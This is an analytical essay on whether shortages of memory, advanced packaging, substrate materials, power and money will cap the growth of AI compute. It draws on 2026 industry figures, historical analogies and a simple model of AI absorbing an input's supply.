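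Then the price of polysilicon collapsed. New plants were opening just as the financial crisis hit and Spain capped its subsidies, and by the end of 2009 a kilogram cost less than $60. After a brief recovery, the price fell to about $20 in 2012. First Solar survived because its panels were cheap to make. Solyndra, a Californian company whose panels were competitive mainly while silicon was expensive, went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee.

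Many panel makers had signed contracts to buy fixed amounts of polysilicon for up to ten years. When the glut pushed the market price below the contract price, they renegotiated or stopped buying. In 2016 an American court ordered a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld to pay almost $800 million to Hemlock, a polysilicon maker in Michigan, for breaking such a contract. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year. Hemlock had also built a $1.2 billion plant in Tennessee, but it closed the plant permanently in 2014 before starting commercial production, partly because China had put duties on American polysilicon.

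### How HBM is made

The chips stacked in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge and loses it when the power goes off. A memory maker turns them into HBM as follows:

1. It makes the DRAM chips on a wafer, leaving room for vertical connections.
2. It etches thousands of narrow holes into each chip and fills them with copper. These connections are called through-silicon vias.
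3. It grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimeter, so that the vias reach both faces.
4. It stacks 8, 12 or 16 chips on a base chip that manages the traffic, and bonds them together.
5. It fills the gaps with resin, which holds the stack together and helps carry away heat, then tests the finished stack.

The newest version, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections per stack, compared with 64 for a typical PC memory module. The extra connections let an accelerator read data much faster, which matters because moving data takes up much of an AI model's running time.

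HBM also takes more silicon per bit. The vias and the circuits that drive so many connections take up area that could have stored data. Stacking wastes more silicon, since one bad bond can ruin a dozen good chips. If each layer goes on correctly 99% of the time, 89% of 12-layer stacks work, but only 85% of 16-layer ones. Micron's manufacturing chief says that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio is increasing (S&P Global, 2026).

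If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary memory, a memory maker that moves 30 of every 100 wafers to HBM produces 20% fewer bits in total. The remaining 70 wafers produce 70 units of ordinary memory, and the other 30 produce only 10 units of HBM.

### Supply and prices in 2026

Micron (2026) reported revenue of $41.5 billion for the quarter that ended in May, about 4.5 times as much as a year earlier. Its cost of goods sold rose only about 10%, so most of the increase came from higher prices rather than more chips. Its gross margin rose from 39% to 85%. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

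Between May 2025 and May 2026, Micron's gross margin rose from 58% to 83% in cloud memory, the division that sells HBM, and from 24% to 87% in memory for phones and PCs. Buyers negotiate much of their HBM supply a year in advance, so HBM prices respond late, while moving wafers to HBM immediately makes ordinary memory scarce and raises its price. Memory makers therefore no longer have an obvious reason to move more wafers to HBM, unless AI companies pay more for it.

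HBM for 2026 sold out before the year began. Micron had allocated all of its supply by the end of 2025. In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, said the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*.

Large customers have responded by signing contracts of about five years. SK Hynix has signed with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, at prices that follow the market within an agreed range. Micron had signed 16 contracts by June, covering roughly a fifth of its DRAM. These customers must pay for the agreed volumes whether they take them or not. Micron's largest contracts cap prices for existing products at the market price of spring 2026 and set a floor that would still give Micron higher margins than it earned in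 any previous boom.

These contracts do for memory makers roughly what pool orders did for American toolmakers, except that customers bear the risk instead of the government. They don't add any memory in the short run, because that requires new factories, which cost $15 billion to $20 billion each, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

| Company | Site | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, South Korea | full capacity by the end of 2026 |
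| SK Hynix | Yongin, South Korea, first phase | full-scale operation in 2027 |
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, HBM packaging and testing | completed by the end of 2027 |
| Micron | Idaho, first new fab | first wafers in the second half of 2027 |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | first output in 2028 |
| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | online by 2028 |

Micron gave the Idaho date in 2025. Full production comes long after the first wafers, so most of this capacity won't matter much before 2028.

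The companies could afford to build more. SK Hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, less than half its operating profit for the third quarter alone. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company plans to give shareholders 100 trillion won, though much of that comes from a one-off investment gain. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes part of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline" by the big producers.

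Micron blames slow construction, a lack of skilled tradespeople, permits and the need for more energy infrastructure. Memory fabs also have to compete for transformers and EUV tools. These obstacles can explain limited supply in 2027, since no amount of money spent in late 2026 could open a new fab that year. The companies could still start more fabs now for 2029, and how many they start depends on how much they fear the next glut.

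### Memory taken from phones and PCs

In February 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that combined prices for DRAM and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of the year. It expected PC prices to rise 17%, PC shipments to fall 10.4% and smartphone shipments to fall 8.4%.

Manufacturers have already passed on some of the cost to buyers. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15% to 20%, and that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the increases unavoidable in June. Sims's *It's not just memory anymore* reports that Micron closed its consumer memory business after almost thirty years and that the games company Valve delayed a new PC. PC makers were also short of ordinary processors, which AI data centers need too. One server maker's wait for them had grown from two weeks to several months.

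Gartner's forecast implies about 28 million fewer PCs and 105 million fewer phones than in 2025. The wafers for their memory could instead supply roughly 1.5 million of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, assuming 16 gigabytes per PC and 8 per phone. Each accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, that uses the same number of wafers as 864 gigabytes of DRAM, enough for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. At 3 kilowatts each, the 1.5 million accelerators would need 4.5 gigawatts of power, less than a quarter of the data center capacity that Patel expected America to add in 2026.

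The real diversion is larger, because manufacturers also put less memory in the devices they still sell. But diversion can't continue for long. CSIS projects that data centers will take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Taking the remaining 30% as well would increase their supply by 43%, enough for about six months of growth in an industry that doubles every year. CSIS also gives a range of 50% to 70%, but even at 50%, diversion would cover only one more doubling.

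Cars, medical devices and telecoms equipment also need memory, and carmakers can't switch suppliers quickly because new parts require long testing. In June, trade groups for these industries asked the American government to intervene. The three big memory makers opposed intervention, as well as letting American companies buy more from Chinese producers, which Apple wanted to do for some of its products.

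Hoarding by buyers makes the memory shortage hard to measure, as it did with steel and copper in wartime. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* mentions reports of hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers. A manufacturer building up a six-month stock of memory would look like a customer in need, then stop ordering as soon as it expected prices to fall.

### The makers' forecasts

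SK Hynix has repeatedly pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage. In October 2025 it expected HBM to be tight "even in 2027", according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). In March 2026 Chey predicted that the shortage would last another four to five years. CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* reports that in July the chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would bring the worst memory shortage in the industry's history and that demand would exceed the company's capacity even after 2030. By October the company was saying that the shortage would last "through 2030".

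Other forecasters broadly agree about the next two years but are less sure about the years after that. Micron expects supply to improve gradually in 2028 but can't tell when it will catch up with demand. In the Gartner report *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, Masters (2026) expects DRAM supply to stay tight through 2030, with no material rebalancing before 2028.

The industry's history gives reasons for doubt. Fortune (2026) calls memory the most brutally cyclical part of the chip business, in which high prices lead manufacturers to overinvest until prices collapse. Qimonda of Germany filed for insolvency in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, which helped leave three large DRAM makers. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, the last glut was in early 2023, when the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock. SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won that year. In the third quarter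 of 2026, it earned about that much every nine days.

Kwak expects the next downturn to be milder. According to 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026), he argues that memory is no longer a simple standardized commodity, and that demand would decline slowly or level off rather than plunge. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* similarly reports that HBM has made the memory market less cyclical, though not free of cycles. HBM is harder to swap between suppliers because each accelerator maker has to approve it. But much of the current profit comes from ordinary memory, which is still close to a commodity. SK Hynix's record third quarter owed a lot to standard server memory.

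The long-term contracts should soften a fall, at least for the volumes they cover. Large cloud companies are far richer than most solar panel makers were, so they are less likely to default. But a supplier may prefer to renegotiate rather than sue a customer that will be buying for decades, and Hemlock's experience shows that a court victory can be worth little.

By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak because investors feared that delays in data center construction and doubts about returns would slow AI spending.

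SK Hynix sees its customers' orders, so its forecast deserves some weight, but it also benefits if those customers sign five-year contracts. The case for a shortage through 2027 is strong, because the factories that could end it will not be running at full rate by then. After that, the forecast depends mostly on AI spending. If spending stopped growing in 2028, just as the new factories opened, memory could go from shortage to glut within a year or so, as polysilicon did.

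### How TSMC multiplied its packaging capacity

An accelerator's eight HBM4 stacks have more than 16,000 data connections, too many for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC's CoWoS packaging process therefore places the logic chips and the memory side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with wiring that connects them.

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which describes the order of the work. Machines attach the chips and memory stacks to a wafer of silicon interposers and fill the gaps with resin. They then grind the back of the wafer until its copper vias show, cut the packages apart and mount each one on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the server. Nvidia moved to a newer version for its Blackwell accelerators, which replaces most of the silicon in the interposer with resin and uses small silicon bridges only where chips meet.

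In 2023 packaging was the limiting input. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that September that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not of AI chips. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and he expected the shortage to ease within a year and a half. But in October 2024 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that supply was still short, even though TSMC was more than doubling its CoWoS capacity that year and would probably double it again in 2025.

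TSMC does not publish the number of wafers it packages. Analysts and the Taiwanese press have estimated monthly capacity as follows:

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about 14,000 |
| End of 2024 | about 35,000 |
| End of 2025 | 70,000 to 80,000 |
| End of 2026 (plan) | about 130,000 |

If TSMC meets its plan, its advanced packaging capacity will have grown ninefold in three years, faster than wartime machine-tool output grew and far faster than ASML plans to expand.

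Packaging is easier to expand, partly because an interposer's wiring is much coarser than a logic chip's, so older lithography tools can print it. TSMC can buy most of the other equipment from more than one supplier. A packaging line can also go into an existing building. In August 2024 TSMC bought a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux for about NT$17 billion (roughly $530 million) instead of building one. Like the toolmakers, TSMC also subcontracts some of the work, particularly the last steps, to firms such as ASE.

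Packaging is also cheap compared with making the chips. TSMC has said that packaging, testing and masks together account for 10% to 20% of its capital budget. When a packaging shortage holds up expensive logic chips, expanding the packaging lines pays for itself quickly, and the risk of idle lines later is small.

A simple calculation can test whether packaging is still the limit. Suppose an interposer is four times the largest area an EUV tool can print in one scan, about right for an accelerator with two large logic chips and eight memory stacks. About 14 fit on a wafer. At 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package about 22 million such accelerators a year. On the simple assumptions used above for EUV tools, they would need:

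| Input | Needed for 22 million accelerators | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 100,000 a month | 150,000 a month, a rough figure for all 3-nanometer production |
| Memory wafers | 580,000 a month | about 2.25 million a month, all DRAM |
| Power | 65 GW | 20 GW, Patel's figure for America in 2026 |

The DRAM total is an inference from OpenAI's reported 2025 agreement to buy up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which CSIS puts at about 40% of world output.

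To get two-thirds of all 3-nanometer wafers and a quarter of all DRAM wafers in 2027, AI companies would have to take still more from phones and computers. Some packages hold network chips instead of accelerators, and some fail, but even half of the planned packaging capacity would handle 33 gigawatts of accelerators a year. So packaging probably stopped being the main limit during 2026, if TSMC kept to its plan. This fits what Wei said in January 2026, that customers had told him their bottleneck was silicon from TSMC, ahead of power and everything else.

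Packaging could become scarce again as packages grow. TSMC plans interposers of 9.5 times the scan area for 2027. Only about five of those fit on a round wafer, leaving more than 40% of its area unused. TSMC and others are developing rectangular panels to avoid this waste. Chip designers that can't get capacity at TSMC can also turn to Intel's EMIB process, which puts small silicon bridges directly into the substrate.

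### Substrate film and glass cloth

The substrate under the interposer consists of layers of copper wiring and insulation on both sides of a stiff core. Nearly all the insulation for high-end chips is a film made by Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for the seasoning monosodium glutamate. Its chemists developed the film in the 1990s from their work on resins. To build each layer, substrate makers press on a sheet of film, drill tiny holes in it with a laser and plate the copper wiring. Rivals such as Sekisui Chemical sell similar films, but a substrate maker's customers have to spend a long time testing any new one for warping and cracking.

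AI chips use a lot of film because their substrates are larger and have more layers. A substrate with twice the area and twice the layers needs four times as much film.

Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the film, but the film is cheap and production is relatively easy to expand. The company reportedly plans to spend about ¥25 billion ($170 million) to raise capacity by half by 2030. On Patel's figures, that is half the price of one EUV tool. If a shortage of film limited accelerator output, Nvidia could pay for another factory with a day's revenue. A fire or earthquake at one of Ajinomoto's few plants is the more serious danger, because it could cut the supply before anyone else was ready to replace it.

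Substrates ran short in 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that supplies would probably stay tight until at least 2025, limiting production of all kinds of chips. Substrate makers then expanded, demand for PCs fell, and in the year to March 2025 the Austrian manufacturer AT&S complained of overcapacity and price pressure in its industry, according to Industriemagazin's *AT&S wächst trotz Preisdruck*. By June 2026 the market had turned again, and AT&S announced an expansion of up to €2 billion in Malaysia, to be financed by long-term customer commitments (Hsiao, 2026, *AT&S to invest up to EUR2 billion in Malaysia*).

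The scarcest material in a substrate has recently been the fine glass cloth in its core. The best type, T-glass, barely expands when heated, so it keeps large substrates from bending. Most of it comes from the Japanese company Nittobo. In Industriemagazin's *Tempo hat den Markt überrascht*, Jan Preibisch, head of strategy at AT&S, attributed the shortage to larger substrates, very fast growth in demand for AI chips, and other uses taking some of the material. AT&S was preparing five alternatives, but the new suppliers still had to improve their yields. It also brought its customers and suppliers together, partly to stop them from counting the same demand twice.

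By September 2026 the main shortage had moved again, from materials to the equipment that makes substrates, according to Wu's *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* (2026).

### Chinese AI chips without imported HBM

The United States created something close to an experiment on HBM supply in December 2024, when it banned exports of HBM to China, including memory made in South Korea with American technology. Chinese companies had expected the ban and stockpiled HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that they had about 13 million stacks, most of them from Samsung. Some stacks reportedly arrived attached to cheap chips with weak solder, so that buyers could remove them.

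Huawei's main accelerator, the Ascend 910C, needs two logic chips and eight memory stacks. The memory stockpile was therefore enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. Huawei had also obtained about 2.9 million logic chips from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the supply, enough for about 1.45 million accelerators if Huawei had no other logic chips. At first, therefore, neither input was much scarcer than the other.

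SemiAnalysis expected that to change once Huawei had used up its imported memory, around the end of 2025. It estimated that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 accelerators. Those accelerators would also need 500,000 logic chips. About 80 fit on a wafer, so SMIC would need only about 1,300 wafers a month at its early-2025 yield of 40%. Published estimates put its 7-nanometer capacity at tens of thousands of wafers a month. Even if phone chips used most of that capacity, SMIC could make several times as many logic chips as CXMT could supply with memory.

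If these estimates are right, a shortage of HBM cut Huawei's potential output in 2026 by well over half. But they are forecasts, and SemiAnalysis and the American government disagreed widely even about output in 2025. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make about 800,000 Ascend chips that year, four times the maximum that the export-control official Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress. Huawei still had plenty of imported memory in 2025, so if Kessler was right, something other than memory limited production that year, most likely SMIC's yields.

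The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because export controls restrict China's access to chipmaking tools as well as memory. Richer buyers have also left Chinese companies short of other inputs. Preibisch said Chinese customers had much less access to T-glass, for example, because the large companies had bought it all.

Huawei has tried to replace the missing HBM with memory of its own design, which it announced in September 2025. One type is cheaper and has about half the data rate of the 910C's memory. Huawei intended it for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory traffic than writing the answer. This lets Huawei build more accelerators than its supply of fast memory would allow, but the ones with the cheaper memory are suited to fewer tasks.

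## Would one slow input cap the growth of AI compute?

Memory makers, chipmakers and data-center owners all report shortages, but a shortage can end within a year or two. The argument that one slow input will hold back AI compute for longer than that has five premises:

1. Compute needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions.
2. At least one input cannot grow faster than some rate within the period.
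3. AI companies cannot keep taking that input from other users.
4. Designers cannot reduce the need for it fast enough.
5. Money or government priority cannot speed up its supply in time.

If all five premises are true, compute can grow only as fast as the supply of the slow input, plus whatever designers save each year by using less of it. Premises 2 to 5 also have to be true of the same input. For example, grid connections are slow to arrive, but a data center can use engines or fuel cells instead. Advanced packaging is hard to replace, but TSMC expanded it quickly.

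### Fixed proportions and slow growth

A server's design largely fixes how much of each input it needs. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 system holds 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors and needs up to 142 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. An owner with 100 racks and enough power for 80 can't run the other 20 by buying more accelerators.

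But the owner could run all 100 racks more slowly. Chips do more work per unit of energy at lower speeds, so cutting each rack's power by a fifth would cut its output by less than a fifth. This is a valid objection to premise 1, but the owner can make this gain only once. Fixed proportions are a reasonable approximation within any one year, and premise 4 covers changes from one generation of chips to the next.

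Every input has some maximum rate of growth, so premise 2 has to specify how fast the input must grow. Suppose AI companies want compute to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, and better designs get 30% more compute each year from the same amount of an input. The supply of that input then has to grow by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.92, a year. TSMC's packaging capacity will have grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year from 2023 to 2026 if the company meets its plan. American machine-tool output almost doubled each year from 1939 to 1942, which would have been just enough. The stock of EUV tools will grow by a factor of only about 1.25 a year on ASML's current plans.

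Growth rates like ASML's partly reflect suppliers' fear of a slump, so they might expand much faster if someone else took the risk. But a memory fab started now could not open by the end of 2027. Premise 2 is therefore strong for the next two or three years and much weaker over ten.

### How long AI can take supply from other users

AI companies can outbid almost anyone for a part that makes up a small share of an accelerator's cost, so for a while they can grow faster than the supply of that part. Four numbers determine how long this can last:

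- s is AI's share of the input at the start.
- G is the factor by which AI compute grows each year.
- g is the factor by which the input's total supply grows each year.
- e is the factor by which compute per unit of the input grows each year.

AI's need for the input grows by G ÷ e a year. If the supply at the start is 1, AI needs s × (G ÷ e)ᵗ after t years, and the supply has grown to gᵗ. AI absorbs the whole supply when the two are equal:

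s × (G ÷ e)ᵗ = gᵗ

Dividing both sides by s and by (G ÷ e)ᵗ, turning the fractions over and taking logarithms gives:

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(G ÷ (g × e))

From then on, compute can grow only by g × e a year. If G is no larger than g × e, AI never uses up the supply.

Suppose AI starts with 20% of the supply of an input. Each year, AI compute grows 2.5 times, the input's supply grows 1.25 times, and designers get 1.3 times as much compute from each unit. AI's share of the supply rises to 31% after one year, 47% after two and 73% after three. It reaches 100% after about 3.7 years, and compute then grows 1.625 times a year. After six years, companies have 38% as much compute as they would have had without the limit.

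The next table keeps G at 2.5 and e at 1.3 and shows how many years AI takes to absorb the supply.

| Growth in supply | AI starts with 5% | 20% | 50% | 70% | Growth in compute afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 5.4 years | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 43% a year |
| 25% a year | 7.0 years | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.5% a year |
| 50% a year | 12.1 years | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 95% a year |

AI's starting share of the supply affects only when the limit is reached. If supply grows 25% a year, halving that share postpones the limit by 1.6 years, but compute growth then slows to the same rate. Faster supply growth both postpones the limit and raises the rate of compute growth afterward.

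Memory is in the right-hand half of the table because data centers take an estimated 50% to 70% of world output. If supply grows 25% a year, AI will take the rest by 2027 or early 2028. The date may be a little later, because some of the data centers' share goes into ordinary servers, and AI companies can outbid the buyers of that memory too.

AI can rarely take the whole supply. When it can't, the formula needs ln(m/s) in place of ln(1/s), where m is the largest share AI can get. This matters most for electricity. Suppose AI uses 3% of a country's electricity, voters will tolerate up to 12%, and supply grows 3% a year. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. On those figures, AI would reach 12% in two and a half years, but would take more than six to use all the country's electricity.

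Microsoft's results show diversion within one company. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from Windows and devices fell 22% and its Xbox hardware revenue fell 14%, while sales at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48%. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* attributed the declines to the rising price of memory. Microsoft has also had to choose between AI customers, and in July it was giving chips to its own Copilot assistant before Azure customers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*.

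### Designing around a shortage

The formula treats e as a constant, but designers work hardest to save whatever is scarce. If they raised the yearly gain from 30% to 60%, the limit in the main example would arrive after 7.2 years instead of 3.7, and compute would still double every year after that. This is a serious objection to premise 4, particularly if the shortage lasts long enough for engineers to design new chips.

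Some savings come only once, though. TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* reports Nvidia's claim that 30% to 40% of a data center's electricity does no useful AI work. About 20 percentage points go to cooling and to distributing and converting power, and another 10 are lost to badly configured racks, failures and restarts. Raising the useful share from 60% to 70% would give 17% more compute from the same power, which would postpone the limit in the electricity example by only about three months.

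The gain also differs by input. Berg and Ho put it at 40% a year for energy but assume 30% for the price of computing. It may be much lower for memory, because HBM takes a growing number of wafers per bit and designers keep adding more of it to each accelerator. Premise 4 is probably strongest for memory and EUV tools and weakest for power.

Better algorithms don't affect the formula, but they let a company do more with the compute it has, so AI could keep improving quickly even if compute growth slowed.

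### What a government could speed up

Berg and Ho estimated how much an American "AI Manhattan Project" could speed up AI. They assumed spending of $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo program. They calculated that such a project could complete a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend.

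The project's chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power. Companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027, and the government could secure equipment and power under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. Berg and Ho therefore didn't expect power to limit the project before chips did.

Private companies have since supplied much of the money. Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, though that includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). A national project would gain more from pooling the chips that separate companies own. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even without faster construction of power plants. But pooling would not increase the country's total number of chips. Putting the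 project first in line for turbines or power would leave other customers with less, as priority ratings did in 1942.

A government could raise total supply by paying for new factories and accepting the loss if demand fell, as the Defense Plant Corporation did. This is the best objection to premise 5, but chip factories take years to build. Micron expects to take nearly three years from breaking ground in Singapore to starting production. If a government guaranteed ten similar memory fabs in January 2027, most of them would start production in late 2029. Money and priority could therefore do a great deal to relieve a memory shortage in 2031, but little to relieve one in 2027 or 2028.

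### Longer lead times for bigger projects

Epoch AI's argument for slower growth does not depend on any single input. It is that investors will pay for compute in stages, and that bigger stages take longer to build. Investors have reason to be cautious, because overestimating the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars would be very costly. A lab can rent up to about $30 million worth of accelerators almost immediately, but chipmakers would have to build new fabs to supply $300 billion worth.

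The size of the slowdown depends on how these waits add up. Epoch AI started from OpenAI's stock of compute in 2025, which was worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it takes 2.9 years to grow tenfold. Adding a year to each tenfold increase would cut annual growth from 120% to 80%, while adding four months would cut it only to 103%.

Adding one year per step would put a trillion-dollar cluster at about 2032. Epoch AI's date of 2035 depends on the stronger assumption that the delays accumulate from one step to the next.

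Investors also seem less willing to wait than the argument requires. Amazon expects its capital spending to rise significantly again in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on its October call with investors. Amazon could judge demand from the data centers it was already running, so it did not have to wait for its newest ones to open. Epoch AI accepts that investors would have less reason to wait if they could predict returns before a product launched. It also thinks a determined government could shorten construction times.

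Epoch AI applies its argument to a lab's total compute. It noted in 2025 that a lab could still increase the compute in its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a bigger share of its machines. This kind of diversion, within a company, also ends once the lab has no more machines to shift to training.

### AI and robots in the factories

*The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organization Forethought, disputes that premise 2 holds in the longer term. It argues that AI could greatly speed up physical production, first by directing human workers and later by running factories staffed by robots.

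In the first stage, workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI systems would watch the work and give each person instructions. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as the average, the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and the number of manual workers could double if people who lost office jobs to AI moved into manual work. These figures are rough guesses, and their product is even less certain.

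More productive workers can't raise output if something else limits it. Boeing cut the labor needed to assemble a B-17 by a factor of seven in three years, but each plane still needed aluminum. Even if AI gave perfect instructions to the coil winders in an electrical transformer factory, production would still have to wait for the drying oven and the test bay. AI-directed labor would help most where a shortage of skilled workers limits output, such as on construction sites without enough electricians.

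In the second stage, robots would build more robots and the factories to make them. Forethought estimates in its main text that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, but concludes in its appendix that doubling would take "a few years". One of its methods uses the fact that American factories produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so they could in principle duplicate themselves in two years. Robots working around the clock under AI management might do it faster, but this calculation leaves out the time needed to build complex factories.

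The result depends heavily on whether supply takes one year or a few years to double. If it doubled every year, g would be 2. With e at 1.3, the input could then support growth of 2.6 times a year, so it would never limit compute growing 2.5 times a year. If supply doubled every three years, g would be 1.26, almost the same as in the main example, and AI would absorb the supply after 3.8 years.

Forethought expects AI to automate physical work later than office work, and thinks making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. So robots are unlikely to help much with fabs due to open in 2027 and 2028. They might help with later fabs, which gives more reason to doubt forecasts of a cap that lasts far into the 2030s.

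### Money and customers

AI companies might run out of money or customers before any physical input limits them. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, but it spent so much on equipment that its free cash flow, the money left after that spending, was minus $42.4 billion (鲍). Free cash flow had also turned negative at Meta and Alphabet (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Shares in all three companies fell by 7% or more around their results.

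Money works like any other input in the formula. If Amazon could increase its capital spending only as fast as its operating cash flow, and each dollar bought 30% more compute every year, its compute would grow 68% a year, close to the 62.5% in the main example. But Amazon can also borrow or sell shares, and it was reportedly trying to sell about $8 billion worth of Nvidia chips to outside investors and rent them back. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion for the quarter. Finance would become a limit only if lenders and shareholders lost confidence.

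Microsoft's order book gave some reason to worry about demand. New commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, and the backlog stayed at about $677 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). But one very large contract can distort bookings, and the backlog was still 73% higher than a year earlier. Amazon's cloud backlog rose to $578 billion.

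The price of renting accelerators is better evidence about demand, because it would fall if customers were scarce. An hour on one of Nvidia's B200 accelerators cost $6.01 in October, up about 40% from its January low, according to 龙 in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”*. So demand was clearly not the limit that month.

Demand could still grow more slowly than the main example assumes. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, to grow about 40% in each of the next two years. If prices fell in line with a 30% yearly gain in compute per dollar, AWS would need about 1.82 times as much compute each year as the year before. At that rate, AI would take 14 years to go from using 20% of an input to using all of it, instead of 3.7. AWS's growth probably understates growth in demand for AI, since AWS also sells a lot of ordinary computing, but the case for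 a cap depends heavily on growth staying very fast.

### Claims about the limit in 2026

People in the industry named at least four different limits in 2026. TSMC's chief executive said its customers' main shortage was of TSMC's silicon. SK Hynix and Micron stressed memory, as did Chuang's (2026) newspaper column, *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) pointed to memory and packaging. TechRadar reports that speakers from Vertiv and Nvidia said the problem was electricity, at an event held by Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment.

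TSMC, the memory makers and Vertiv each emphasized something they sell. Talk of a shortage helps them raise prices or sign long contracts, although they know their own order books better than anyone. Nvidia has a different interest, since customers who think they lack the power to run its chips may complain less when the chips are late. The investment bank Morgan Stanley warned that American data centers would be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, and banks earn fees from financing power plants. Dylan Patel, who expects EUV tools to become the limit, runs a firm that sells research on the chip industry.

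Companies' internal documents are more useful because nobody wrote them to impress investors or customers. On October 21, Business Insider reported on emails showing that AWS expected about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August under a process called Early Rack Receipt, and another $3 billion worth every month afterward. The process lets AWS take ownership of racks before the data centers are ready for them. Some racks were in warehouses because their intended sites had space but not enough power. IBTimes UK cautions that the incoming racks were not necessarily all idle. Amazon called storing finished hardware near its destination "best business practice".

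If a rack costs $4 million, the $5 billion would buy about 1,250 racks with 90,000 accelerators. Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 185,000 a month. At that rate, Amazon would install the whole August delivery in about two weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Jassy's count probably includes Amazon's own, less powerful chips. Several months of stock would be strong evidence of a power shortage, but two weeks of stock could just reflect careful scheduling.

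Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, estimated in September that $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips might be in storage or without power across the industry, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). That is 40 to 60 times the value of Amazon's August delivery. Patel put the cost of a complete one-gigawatt data center at $50 billion, so that much hardware would be enough for at least 4 to 6 gigawatts. He expected America to add 20 gigawatts during 2026. A stock of the size Zitron estimated would make power the main limit for much of the industry, but the Amazon emails are evidence for only a small part of it.

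Nothing in the October earnings calls suggested the opposite problem, powered buildings standing empty for lack of chips. Jassy said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, less than the $50 billion or more it had forecast, because some cloud capacity from other companies arrived late (NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*). About three-quarters of its spending went on short-lived equipment such as memory and storage (The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026)), so Microsoft evidently had buildings for it.

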